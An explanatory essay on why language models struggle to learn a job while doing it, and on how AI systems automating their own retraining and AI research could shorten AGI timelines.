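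Much of what people learn at work is not in any manual. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports in a discussion on Leiter Reports that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that the models train on written decisions, which often leave out judges' decisive reasons, especially in appeal courts. A new judge can pick up such reasons from colleagues over months. A model would have to notice them during use and retain them, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for retaining new experiences. Notes can partly make up for this if the model can put what it has learned into words and find the right note when it needs it.

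So a system that developers can train for any job may still be poor at learning a job while doing it. When developers retrain a model, people do part of the learning by noticing that the job has changed, deciding which examples would help and checking the result. If AI systems took over those steps and cut the six months to a week, the whole process would learn new jobs faster than most employees do. It could then come close to meeting ARC Prize's definition of AGI, even if every model it produced was narrow.

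*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if language models can't reason in new situations, and neither larger models nor added tools fix this, then dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. But one reply to the post describes how narrow systems could shorten the wait. Language models good enough at AI research might search for better learning algorithms, and the models built on these could repeat the search more effectively. AI research is a single field with measurable results, so developers could cover it in training long before nursing or law.
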